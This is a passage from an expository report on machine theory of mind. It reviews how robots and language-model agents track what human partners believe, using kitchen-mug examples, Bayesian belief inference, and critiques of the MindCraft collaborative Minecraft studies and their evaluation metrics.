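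Having a mind does not guarantee good coordination either. In another simulation, a crew was trying to find out whether fuel was leaking from one wing or the gauge was faulty. A leak would unbalance the aircraft, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the captain already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

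Klein and colleagues call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know it and has no idea there is anything to ask about, so the first party takes the lack of questions as confirmation. The first officer had attributed the wrong belief to the captain, and a robot that tracks beliefs could make the same mistake. If it wrongly recorded that the person had seen it move the mug, it would take "I'll get the mug" as confirmation and step aside to clear the way to the dishwasher.

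## How an agent can represent a partner's beliefs

The first officer wrongly assumed that the captain already knew about the leak. To avoid this kind of mistake, a robot needs evidence of what its partner believes. It can track what happened in front of its partner, watch what they do, or listen to what they say. Each kind of evidence can be misleading, and tracking beliefs takes more work as the number of objects, people and levels of belief grows.

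### Recording who saw what

The simplest method is to keep a separate record of the world for each person in the household, extending the robot's second entry for the mug. The robot updates a person's record only after events that the person perceived or heard about.

In *An implemented theory of mind to improve human-robot shared plans execution* (2016), Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami describe a robot that keeps a record of what it estimates its partner knows about the surroundings and about the state of their goals, plans and actions. The robot can then tell the partner about something they missed while away.

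Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, apply the same idea to language models that answer questions about stories. Let E be the state of the kitchen at time t and u a person in the household. The update has two steps:

- Oₜ = Ω(Eₜ, u). The function Ω picks out the part of the kitchen that u can perceive, including any message that reaches u.
- Bₜ = Γ(Bₜ₋₁, Oₜ). The function Γ combines u's previous beliefs with what u has just perceived.

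The second step does not use the true state of the kitchen, so a change can enter a person's record only if that person observed it or heard about it. The table applies both steps to the mug example and adds a housemate.

| Event | Robot's own record | Record for the person | Record for the housemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are in the kitchen, with the mug in view | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf |
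| The person leaves, and the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher while the housemate watches | Dishwasher | Shelf | Dishwasher |
| The housemate leaves, and the robot moves the mug to a cupboard | Cupboard | Shelf | Dishwasher |
| The person returns and looks at the empty shelf | Cupboard | Not on the shelf | Dishwasher |
| The robot tells the person where the mug is | Cupboard | Cupboard | Dishwasher |

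After the robot's second move, all three records differ. The fourth row needs a rule about absences, because the person has learned something without seeing the mug.

A record of each person's beliefs takes up little space. A robot that tracks 50 objects for itself and three people needs 200 entries, and each time an object changes, it must check whether each person could see the change. Higher-order beliefs take more space, because the robot needs a separate record for each chain, such as "what the person thinks the housemate thinks". With three people, there are 3 first-order records, 9 second-order records and 27 third-order records. The third-order records alone need 1,350 entries for the 50 objects.

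UserHarness uses rules to update nested beliefs instead of working through each chain from scratch. When several people watch an event together, the rules record that each person believes the others saw it. Once someone leaves, the rules stop making these updates for that person. This is much like Clark and Marshall's copresence heuristic written as a program.

The method assumes that people notice what is in front of them, remember it and draw no conclusions about what they missed. But someone who knows that the robot always clears the shelf after breakfast may guess that the mug is in the dishwasher, while the record will still place the mug on the shelf. If a visibility check is wrong, the resulting entry stays wrong until another event corrects it, and any second-order records based on it will be wrong too.

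Devin and Alami's robot consulted its records only while carrying out a plan, so it could react to a change the person had missed but not prepare for one. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) brought this reasoning into planning, as in their later pasta example, so that the robot can decide in advance whether and when to communicate. But the planner has to update the records along every sequence of events it considers, and if the person has four options at each of five decision points, there are 1,024 sequences.

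### Estimating what someone can see in a house

In a written story, the text usually makes clear who is in the room. A household robot has to work this out from its camera. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system that does so while a robot follows a person around a house. It starts with the same map of objects for the robot and the person, then updates the two maps separately:

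1. It detects objects with a colour camera and a depth sensor, and updates the robot's map.
2. It finds the person and estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable at room-length distances.
3. It selects the objects on the robot's map that fall within the person's field of view and are not behind a wall.
4. It uses the positions of those objects to update the person's map.

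If the robot loses sight of the person, it works out a possible path from where it last saw them to where they reappear, and assumes they saw whatever was visible along the way.

Kolb and colleagues tested the system in simulation with a scenario called "Parents are Out!" A person leaves a tidy house, most of the objects are moved, and the person returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. The researchers measured how far apart the person's actual map and the robot's estimate of it placed each object. The average distance was about 0.36 metres, substantially less than the person's own error about where the objects were.

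Part of the 0.36-metre error came from the simulator. Even when nothing in the house moved, the error was as high as 0.25 metres because the simulator did not provide exact camera positions. Giving the system perfect information about objects and people did not reduce the error, so faulty vision was not the main problem.

An average distance does not show how often the robot would send someone to the right cupboard. If the robot were exactly right about 19 objects and 7.2 metres off on the twentieth, the average would also be 0.36 metres. The measure also treats objects of the same class as interchangeable, so confusing two mugs would not affect the result unless the robot had been told to treat them as different classes.

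A larger limitation is that the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their map by the same procedure as the robot. The test therefore shows that a robot that sees only part of the house can reconstruct what an ideally attentive person would believe, but not how well it would do with someone who walks past the mug without noticing it because they are reading a message.

Because the system fills in the person's map from the robot's, it copies the robot's mistakes. If the person moves the mug while the robot is elsewhere, both maps may still show it on the shelf, and the robot will find no disagreement between them. The system also updates the person's map when an object comes into view, but not when an object is missing from its old place. As described, it would leave the mug on the shelf in the person's map even after the person had looked at the empty shelf.

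Kolb and colleagues then used the differences between the maps to choose what the robot should mention before an activity such as cooking or doing laundry. A language model picked the objects it judged relevant from those the person was wrong about. When it reasoned about one object at a time, 77% of its choices were relevant, and it found 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list at once, 56% of its choices were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant objects. The researchers preferred the one-at-a-time version because they expected people to prefer fewer recommendations to wrong ones.

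Kolb and colleagues also ran the same core program on a Stretch RE2, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot could maintain a map, find a person and estimate that person's beliefs, though with substantial hardware limitations. This was a demonstration, and they give no accuracy figures for it.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no judgement that someone saw an object with a degree of confidence. A robot with such probabilities can revise them when the person acts, using Bayes' rule:

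P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the probability the robot gave to each combination of belief and goal before the person acted. The term before it is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the two terms for each combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

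Suppose the robot is fairly sure that the person glimpsed it moving the mug to the dishwasher, so it assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the person thinking the mug is on the shelf. The person says "I'll get the mug", which makes the goal clear, and heads towards the shelf. Someone with that goal would head there with probability 0.9 if they thought the mug was on the shelf, and 0.1 if they thought it was in the dishwasher.

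| Where the person thinks the mug is | Probability before | Probability of heading for the shelf | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Dishwasher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The robot decides whether to speak by comparing penalties. Suppose an interruption has a penalty of 1 and a wasted search has a penalty of 5. Before the person moves, the expected penalty for silence is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the robot says nothing. Once the person heads for the shelf, the expected penalty rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the robot speaks.

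With these penalties, the robot should speak whenever the probability of a false belief is above 0.2. The person's walk towards the shelf would raise the probability past this threshold even from a starting value of 0.03. But if the robot had recorded with certainty that the person saw the move, the starting value would be 0. Multiplying 0 by 0.9 still gives 0, so no action by the person could change the robot's estimate. A robot that combines the two methods should therefore use visibility to set the starting probabilities, but never set them to exactly 0 or 1.

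The person's goal matters as much as their belief. Suppose the person said nothing, and the robot thinks they are equally likely to want the mug or a plate. The person knows the plate is on the shelf.

| Belief about the mug and goal | Probability before | Probability of heading for the shelf | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, wants the mug | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Dishwasher, wants the mug | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
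| Shelf, wants a plate | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Dishwasher, wants a plate | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Only the first row leads to a wasted search, so the expected loss from staying silent is about 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, and the robot should stay quiet. In the first case, the same walk justified a warning, and the only difference is that the person had announced what they wanted.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed a fuller version of this method to explain how people infer what others believe and want. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a parking space behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted food from a Mexican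 truck, which never appeared, and that he had wrongly thought it was probably behind the building.

For a single action, the model multiplies four terms:

- the starting probability of the person's beliefs and desires and of the situation;
- the probability of what the person sees in that situation;
- the probability of the person's new beliefs, given the old ones and what they saw;
- the probability of the action, given the new beliefs and the desires.

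In this model, people usually take the best action available but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × utility), where utility measures how good the action is for the person and β measures how reliably they choose well. If heading for the shelf is worth 2.2 units more than heading for the dishwasher and β is 1, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the kitchen example. If β is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25. The walk is then weaker evidence and raises the probability of a false belief only to 0.25, which is just enough for the robot to speak.

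In two experiments, the model closely matched people's judgements about what someone believed and wanted. Baker and colleagues compared it with simpler models, including one in which the person always knows where everything is. That simpler model could not capture participants' judgements about false beliefs. These results support the main model as an account of how people reason about others, but they don't show that a robot using it would be right about its partner.

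The calculation can quickly become too large. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places have almost ten million possible arrangements, and a full description of someone's uncertainty needs a probability for each. If the robot treats the objects' locations as independent, it needs only 50 probabilities, but it can't represent how learning where one object is would change the person's beliefs about the others. For example, someone who discovers that the robot has put one dirty mug in the dishwasher will probably guess that it has put the other dirty mugs there too.

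The robot can limit the work by saving this kind of reasoning for surprises. In Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton's *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, when a human teammate does something unexpected, the robot simulates several versions of that person with different knowledge and beliefs to find the most likely cause. This resembles how people seem to attribute beliefs on demand in the director task, and it has the same drawback that it starts only after a surprise.

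When the robot misjudges what someone saw, Bayesian inference can produce a plausible but wrong explanation. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that people register everything in their line of sight, in any direction. Suppose the person looks straight at the open dishwasher but fails to notice the mug, then walks to the shelf. A robot that is nearly certain they saw the mug will probably conclude that they want something else, so it will be wrong about both their goal and their knowledge.

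### Belief records in language-model agents

A language model can be asked where the person thinks the mug is, but it has usually read that the mug is in the dishwasher, and this may affect its answer. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the model follow UserHarness's rules. On five sets of questions about written stories, GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, averaged 73% when it answered directly and 96% with UserHarness. It averaged 78% when told only to organise its reasoning around what the character observed, believed and wanted. This suggests that the gain depended on enforcing the rules outside the model's free-form reasoning.

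Without a language model, the rules averaged 76% correct. They answered every question correctly in one set but only 7% in another, where the program needed a model to interpret the stories. When the program used a model, the remaining errors were mostly on harder questions, including those about deeply nested beliefs. Qian and colleagues had refined the rules using the test questions, though not the answers, and they warn that some of the tests may overestimate how well models understand beliefs.

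Other researchers have built belief estimates into agents that hold conversations. Bara and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a partner's beliefs from recorded games, whereas Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*, prompt a language model for its estimates at each turn. Their system, MindDial, works in two steps:

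1. The model reads the conversation and the agent's private information. It writes down what the agent currently believes and what it thinks the partner believes.
2. The model, or another one, writes a reply intended to resolve the difference between the two.

Qiu and colleagues tested MindDial on a game in which two agents have private lists of friends and must find the one friend on both lists. If Alice estimates that the shared friend is Joe Smith and that Bob believes it is Joe Davis, she replies, "No, Smith." The paper's abstract mentions three levels of belief, but MindDial makes only these two estimates. Qiu and colleagues call the estimate of the partner's belief "second-order", but it is first-order in this report's terminology.

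The table shows the percentage of conversations in which both agents chose the right friend.

| Model | No estimates | Own belief only | Partner's belief only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 36.3 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 76.0 |

GPT-3.5 improved most, but much of its gain came from writing down its own belief rather than tracking its partner's. GPT-4 barely improved with estimates of both its own and its partner's beliefs, and did worse with only the partner's. In a second task, where agents bargained over camping supplies, adding both estimates raised the share of GPT-4's conversations that ended in an efficient deal from 8% to 20%. A deal was efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

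The friend lists never change, so neither agent can miss an event. MindDial is therefore better evidence about combining private information than about the mug problem. Its estimates depend on how the model interprets the conversation, and if the model misreads the partner, the reply will correct a mistake the partner has not made. The estimates also add computation at every turn.

*MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) adds belief records to agents that write short programs to act in Minecraft. Each agent has beliefs about what it perceives, its task, its conversations and its partner, and it generates each of these four kinds with a separate call to a language model. For every partner, the agent keeps a graph that links the partner's perceptions, beliefs and desires to the partner's actions.

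In Lică and colleagues' experiments, the agents by default talk only after one of them fails at a task. A separate language model then uses the conversation to update their beliefs. One weak agent could not collect dirt because it wrongly believed it needed tools. A stronger agent inferred this mistake from what its partner wrote and explained that dirt can be dug by hand. Reasoning about the partner's perspective raised success rates by up to 13%.

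The agent updates its graph of the partner's beliefs through conversation, so the graph may miss whatever the partner does not mention. In a version where agents could choose when to ask for help, those running on Mistral-7B, a small model, never asked. An agent that is confident in a false belief gives its partner no reason to revise the partner's graph of that agent's beliefs.

Agents with equally weak models could also make each other worse. When pairs running on Mistral-7B worked together, their success at collecting wood fell from 33.3% to 20.8%. Lică and colleagues report that these pairs reinforced each other's mistakes. Pairs running on Mixtral did better after guidance from GPT-4, and their success at collecting dirt rose from 62% to 79% over seven more rounds of conversation. Knowing what a partner believes evidently helps more when at least one partner has a correct belief to share.

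Each additional partner adds work, because the agent needs another graph and has to interpret another conversation. A written description of someone's beliefs is more flexible than a table, since it can include reasons and misunderstandings that nobody anticipated. But the text itself doesn't prevent the model from forgetting an entry or contradicting it later.

### Estimating what the person thinks the robot knows

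A person can have correct beliefs about an object, such as a mug, but still misjudge what the robot knows. For example, someone teaching a robot where things go may stop too early because they think it has understood. To detect this mistake, the robot needs a second-order estimate of what the person thinks it knows.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a virtual learner that makes such estimates. A person teaches it a secret rule for sorting cards into two bins by colour, fill, number or shape. For example, one rule puts red cards in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner responds with a comment about what it knows.

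A teacher with this rule in mind may keep placing red and blue cards because they seem most typical of the rule. But if the red cards are also all diamonds, the learner cannot tell whether colour or shape matters. The teacher may also take vague remarks as signs that the learner has understood.

The learner compares several models of the teacher, with and without these biases, and gives more weight to the ones that best predict the teacher's choices. Each model includes an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner knows. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.4 to colour being the relevant feature, but estimates that the teacher thinks the learner's probability is 0.9. If the gap matters enough, the learner points it out, saying that the teacher seems to want it to know that the feature is colour, but that the feature could still be shape.

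Callaghan and colleagues analysed results from 30 people, each of whom taught this learner and two others that had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fairer, the other learners also sometimes gave two comments. One did so whenever the second-order model would have prompted it, and the other at random times.

After receiving two comments, people chose significantly more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the other two learners. They also rated its feedback as more useful. They did not finish significantly faster, spend less time on each choice or feel more confident about what the learner knew, and many said that the three learners seemed the same. A second-order estimate can therefore improve what people teach, but the study provides little evidence that it saves time in this simple game.

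The method requires a lot of computation even for this simple task, because the learner has to combine each of 24 possible rules with several models of the teacher, each of which contains a model of the learner. Callaghan and colleagues made this manageable by having the learner update its beliefs without calculating the best long-term plan. They modelled only two biases and acknowledge that the method must use less computation before it can handle more complex tasks. It would also fail if the teacher did not read one of the comments, because the learner would assume the teacher knew about it.

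Sometimes the person reveals such a belief by asking a question. When a user asks the wheelchair robot built by Besch and colleagues why it cannot pick up a thermos, the question suggests that the user thinks the robot can see one. To find the mismatch, the robot checks whether it knows what a thermos is, whether it currently sees one, whether it has learned the action and whether something is preventing it now. These checks take much less computation than maintaining a nested model.

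### Acting so that others can read the plan

A robot can also use its actions to influence what people think it is doing. If it carries a mug towards a table and a shelf that stand side by side, an observer cannot tell which one it is heading for. By curving away from the table, it can show without speaking that it is going to the shelf. Researchers call this legible planning. Persiani and Hellström (2026) treat it as a second-order problem in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, because the robot has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot intends.

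Their program first generates many plans that reach the robot's goal. It then rewrites each one as the observer would see it, for example by leaving out actions that the observer would miss. To predict which goal the observer will infer, it calculates a ratio for each possible goal:

R = (cost of the best plan for that goal) / (cost of the best plan for that goal that includes the observed actions)

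The ratio is 1 if the robot's actions so far fit an efficient route to the goal, and lower if they look like a detour. The probability of the observed actions under a given goal is proportional to e^(R/τ). A smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to detours.

Suppose the shelf and the table are both four steps away, and the observer has no prior expectation about which one the robot is heading for. After two steps straight ahead, the robot could still reach either in four steps total, so both ratios are 1 and the observer gives each goal a probability of 0.5. If the robot instead curves away from the table, it might need five steps in total to reach the shelf, one more than the direct route, and ten to reach the table. The ratios are then 0.8 and 0.4, and with τ = 0.2 the observer gives the shelf a probability of about 0.88.

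The program chooses the plan with the best balance between clarity and length. Persiani and Hellström tested it on nine kinds of planning problem, using simulated observers. When they ignored length, the clearest plans were on average about twice as long as the shortest ones, and about six times as long in a problem about stacking blocks. When they penalized length heavily, the plans were as short as possible but hardly clearer. The study did not test whether people would find the plans easier to read.

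The program has more work to do when there are more possible goals, because it has to find and compare plans for each one. If several observers have different views, it would also need a separate version of the robot's plan for each observer, and a detour that makes the goal clear to one might confuse another.

Legible planning is especially vulnerable to mistakes about what the observer can see. Persiani and Hellström describe a robot searching a dangerous building while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot assumes the map shows no obstacles, so it expects the commander to read a detour as a clue to its destination. If the map does show obstacles, the commander may think the robot is just going around them.

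## What partners believe during a joint task: the MindCraft studies

The designers of the search robot had to guess what the commander could see on the map. Bara and colleagues instead interrupted pairs of people during a shared task and asked each person what they believed. Other researchers have since used the recordings to test programs that predict those beliefs. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) puts the recordings in what may be the most interesting class of new test material. Researchers still disagree about what the programs' successes show.

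### A game that stops to ask questions

MindCraft is a modified version of Minecraft. Two players in different places had to produce a target material, such as an emerald block, and could communicate only through the game's text chat. They could mine a block to get a new kind of block, or stack two blocks to turn them into a third kind. Each player had a diagram with arrows from ingredients to products, but some arrows were missing. Each kind of block responded only to certain tools, which players received at random.

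Every 75 seconds the game paused, and each player answered three questions. The questions were paired, so that one player answered about themselves while the other guessed that player's answer.

| Topic | Question to one player | Question to the other | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | Maya: have you made blue wool? | Leo: has the other player made blue wool? | Yes, maybe, no |
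| Knowledge | Leo: do you know how to make yellow wool? | Maya: does the other player know how to make it? | Yes, maybe, no |
| Current task | Leo: what are you making now? | Maya: what is the other player making now? | 21 materials |

Bara and colleagues recorded 100 games with 29 people. An average game lasted a little over seven minutes and contained about 20 messages. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on outside annotators to infer afterwards what people had believed. An annotator who has watched the whole recording can easily assume a player knew about something they missed. Asking the players avoids this problem.

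The questions may also have changed the collaboration, since a question about blue wool suggests to both players that blue wool matters. Players who agreed about a completed task sent more messages in the next 75 seconds than players who disagreed, though the two groups had sent similar numbers beforehand. Bara and colleagues think the players who agreed were elaborating their plans. Games without pauses would show how much of the talk the questions produced.

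### How agreement developed

Players agreed about completed tasks around 80% of the time throughout the game. Their agreement about what each player knew rose as the game went on. Agreement about the current task rose most, from about 12% to over 60%. Bara and colleagues conclude that partners' beliefs about each other become more aligned the longer they work together, and that completed tasks are easier to agree on because players can see the results.

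The percentages for different topics are hard to compare because some answers are much easier to guess than others. If two players each said "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, regardless of what had happened, their answers would match 68% of the time. If they guessed among 21 equally likely materials, their answers would match about 5% of the time. So 60% agreement on the current task may reflect more understanding than 80% on completed tasks.

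The rise over time may also be because fewer materials are left to make as the game goes on. Early in a game, a partner could be making any of several materials. Near the end, often only the target is left, and both players have known from the start what it is, so even a player who had paid no attention to their partner could guess correctly.

Talking probably helped too. Players sent fewer messages before they disagreed about the current task than before they agreed. It is hard to tell from a few actions what someone is trying to make, especially with an incomplete plan, but that person can explain it in a message.

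In a pilot of 32 games, Bara and colleagues varied whether the partners had the same recipes and whether they had the same tools, with eight games in each condition.

| Tools | Recipes | Average messages | Average duration | Agreement: completed task | Agreement: knowledge | Agreement: current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10 | 4 min 25 s | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Same | Different | 15 | 6 min 52 s | 65% | 73% | 23% |
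| Different | Same | 22 | 8 min 5 s | 78% | 59% | 44% |
| Different | Different | 28 | 7 min 49 s | 65% | 39% | 31% |

Partners talked more when they had different tools or recipes, as expected from premise 1. The difference in tools seems to have mattered more, perhaps because a player needs to explain a recipe only once but has to ask for help each time they need their partner's tool.

The first row fits poorly with premise 1. Partners with the same recipes and tools finished fastest, yet they knew what each other was making only 18% of the time. They did share the whole plan, which may have been all the common ground they needed. However, the percentages fit totals of only 17 to 27 paired questions per condition, so the difference between 44% and 31% would come from 12 matches out of 27 and 8 out of 26.

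### What a matching answer shows

Bara and colleagues define common ground as agreement between the paired answers. Researchers can count this agreement, but the definition is much weaker than those philosophers use. Suppose Maya makes blue wool on the far side of the field. The table shows four ways she and Leo could both come to answer "yes".

| What happened | Counted as common ground | Common ground in the stricter sense |
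|---|---|---|
| They watched the block appear, and each saw the other watching | Yes | Yes |
| Leo saw it appear, but Maya thinks he missed it | Yes | No |
| Leo missed it and guessed | Yes | No |
| Maya made cyan wool, mistook it for blue and told Leo, who believed her | Yes | Yes, but it is false |

The match in the second row shows that Leo's guess about Maya is right. It doesn't show that Maya knows he is right, and nobody asked her. She may waste time telling him about the wool, or wait for him to ask. The two have something like mutual knowledge, but not common knowledge.

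The case in the fourth row causes the most trouble in practice, because the two partners will build the wrong thing together and their answers don't reveal the mistake. Researchers could catch it by comparing the answers with the game's log of everything that happened.

The measure can also miss common ground. If Leo has told Maya that he has lost track of the wool, they both know he is unsure, but his answer of "maybe" will not match her "yes".

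These answers are also a limited test of belief tracking, because Maya is rarely wrong about what she has made. Leo only has to know what happened to predict her answer, so the robot with a single record of the kitchen would do as well here as the robot with two. A harder test would be to ask Maya whether Leo thinks she has made blue wool, because he may have missed it. Leo's own answer is in the data, but none of the paired questions required Maya to predict it.

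A match is therefore best understood as a correct first-order attribution. It is still useful because it shows that what one partner believes about the other agrees with what the other reports.

### Predicting the players' answers

Bara and colleagues then trained neural networks to take one player's place when the game paused. A network in Leo's place received some or all of the information he had: one image per second of his view, the chat, and his partial plan. From this, it had to predict Maya's answers about herself.

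They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores here run from 0 to 100. A program with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40% scores 53, which is closer to the lower figure. For questions with several possible answers, Bara and colleagues averaged the scores for each answer, giving more weight to more common answers.

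On completed tasks, the best network scored 53.6 using only video and the player's plan. The five other versions, which used a different design or included the chat, scored between 39.8 and 45.6. Bara and colleagues concluded that the shared environment shapes partners' understanding of each other more than language does.

Adding the chat to the best network lowered its score to 43.9, even though the network still had all the information in the video. With only about 60 games to learn from, it probably picked up accidental patterns in the chat that did not hold in other games. People may well rely on sight to follow a partner's progress, but the comparison does not support such a broad conclusion, because it mostly reflects how well one network could learn from a small collection of games.

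In a later master's thesis, *Multimodal LLM for Theory of Mind Modeling in Collaborative Tasks*, Thewes (2024) calculated how well a program would do if it ignored the game and always gave the most common answer. He used an enlarged collection of games, so his figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Topic | Always the commonest answer | Best network in 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
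| Completed task | 35.0 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Knowledge | 54.1 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| Current task | 5.3 | 8.5 | 46.0 |

On the knowledge question, always answering "yes" scores higher than the network and within four points of the players. A good score on this question is therefore weak evidence that a program, or even a person, has worked out what a partner knows. The current-task question is more revealing, because people did far better on it than any program that always gives the same answer, while the networks did hardly better than such a program.

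### Filling the gaps in a plan

In the follow-up study, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected 60 more games and asked whether a program could tell what was missing from its partner's plan, which would let it supply the missing part. They called this problem collaborative plan acquisition.

They represent the complete plan as a graph (V, E), where V is the set of materials and E is the set of arrows from ingredients to products. Leo starts with (V, E_Leo) and Maya with (V, E_Maya). Each sees all the materials but only some of the arrows, and together they have every arrow. A program in Leo's position has two tasks:

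- Find Leo's own missing knowledge, which is every arrow in E that is not in E_Leo.
- Find Maya's missing knowledge, which is every arrow in E that is not in E_Maya.

The second task, finding the arrows Maya lacks, is much easier. Together the two players have every arrow, so any that Maya lacks must be on Leo's plan, and the program only has to decide which of his arrows she does not have. To find the arrows missing from Leo's own plan, it has to consider ones he has never seen.

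Suppose there are 10 materials and 14 arrows, and each player lacks 4 of the arrows, so Leo has 10. There are 90 possible arrows between different materials, which leaves 80 candidates for Leo's own gaps, and 4 of them are right. The candidates for Maya's gaps are the 10 arrows Leo has, and 4 of them are right. A program that tossed a coin for each candidate would find half of the right arrows in both tasks. But its precision would be 5% for Leo's gaps and 40% for Maya's, so it would score about 9 and 44.

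Bara and colleagues also tested whether giving the program information about the partner's state of mind helped. They trained separate networks to predict the partner's answers to the three kinds of question, and another to recognise "dialogue moves", the purpose of each message, such as asking for a recipe or reporting that a step is done. They then froze these networks and fed their internal activity, rather than their outputs, to the network that looked for missing arrows. The table gives the F1 scores, calculated over all arrows at the end of each game.

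| Features added | Own missing knowledge | Partner's missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 71.3 |
| Completed tasks | 20.4 | 72.5 |
| Knowledge | 19.0 | 74.4 |
| Current task | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Dialogue moves | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| Current task and dialogue moves | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| All four | 17.4 | 73.5 |

The best versions gained about four points on each task. Bara and colleagues tried all fifteen combinations of the four kinds of features, so the highest score on each task is probably partly due to luck. Using all four kinds together helped the program very little with gaps in its own knowledge.

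It is also odd that the features for the current task helped most. They came from a network that scored at most 14.9 at predicting what the partner was making, compared with 46 for people. The features for completed tasks helped less, although they came from a network that scored 59.3. If the features helped because they captured what the partner was thinking, one would expect those from the more accurate network to help more.

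The scores for the partner's gaps are high but hard to interpret on their own. If Maya lacked 55% of Leo's arrows, a program that always answered "missing" would find every gap with 55% precision and score 71. The rows can still be compared with each other, because every version was tested on the same games.

A more serious problem is that the correct answers are based on the plans the players had at the start and never change. If Leo tells Maya in the second minute how to make blue wool, the correct answer at the end of the game is still that she doesn't know the recipe, so a program that tracked her beliefs perfectly would lose points. Bara and colleagues count it as a strength that the networks with added features changed their predictions less often during a game. Stable predictions help when the answers are fixed, but anyone tracking Maya's beliefs should change their estimate when she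 learns something.

The program could still be useful early in the game, before anyone has shared the recipe. But its predictions improved as the game went on, so Maya may already have asked for it by the time they are reliable.

Bara and colleagues recommend, based on the difference between the two tasks, that an agent tell its partner what the partner probably doesn't know and ask about what it doesn't know itself. The advice is sensible, but they derived it from recordings of people and did not test it with an agent in the game. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) compares language-model agents that can share information, ask for it, do both or do neither.

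### Whether the added features tracked beliefs

In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) challenged the explanation for the four-point gains. The 2023 network read each plan as a list of materials, one material at a time. Bortoletto and colleagues instead used a network designed for graphs. Performance on the agent's own missing knowledge nearly doubled, and the gain from the theory-of-mind features shrank.

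The plan's structure may matter so much because of how the game hides recipes. The game removes all the arrows into a material at once, so a person looking at the diagram can see which materials have no recipe. In the example with 10 materials, Leo's 4 missing arrows would belong to two recipes. If he can tell which two products those recipes make, he has only 18 arrows to consider instead of 80. A network that has not learned this pattern from the list will waste most of its guesses.

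The features helped less when a better network represented the plan, which suggests that they had mainly made up for a poor representation of it. If they had supplied information about Maya's beliefs that the plan does not contain, they should have remained useful. The better network was still far from perfect, so there was room for further improvement.

Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that the features probably reflected patterns in the data with no visible link to theory of mind. The amount of chat could be one such pattern, since partners with different recipes sent more messages in the pilot than partners with the same ones. A network trained to predict the current task might encode how much the players were talking. This would help another network estimate how many arrows were missing, without either network needing to represent anyone's beliefs.

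Their result undermines the inference that these features improved plan acquisition because they tracked beliefs, but it does not show that belief tracking is useless for the task. The features came from a network that could hardly predict what a partner was making, so they were a poor substitute for accurate estimates. The improved network might also have learned on its own to estimate the partner's knowledge from the chat, which would make separate features redundant. All these programs only made predictions about recorded games, so the results do not show whether a better estimate would have helped Maya and Leo finish sooner.

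### A language model with the same games

Thewes, whom Bortoletto supervised, used Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, for the problem. He supplied the partial plan and the most relevant chat messages as text, along with video. He fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples from the games but added no theory-of-mind features. His thesis compares the results with those of the best versions of the two earlier systems.

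| System | Own missing knowledge | Partner's missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 network | 28.4 | 66.8 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 75.6 | 78.8 |

The scores for the 2023 network differ from those in the original study, so the rows are best compared only with each other. The graph network improved on its predecessor only for the agent's own gaps. It did worse on the partner's gaps, the task closer to theory of mind. The language model did well on both tasks, with almost no difference between its two scores.

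Thewes believes Mistral had already acquired the foundations of theory of mind during its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it what the questions required. Before fine-tuning, it scored only 1.6 on its own gaps and 11.0 on its partner's. Many of its answers were in the wrong format, but many were also wrong in substance.

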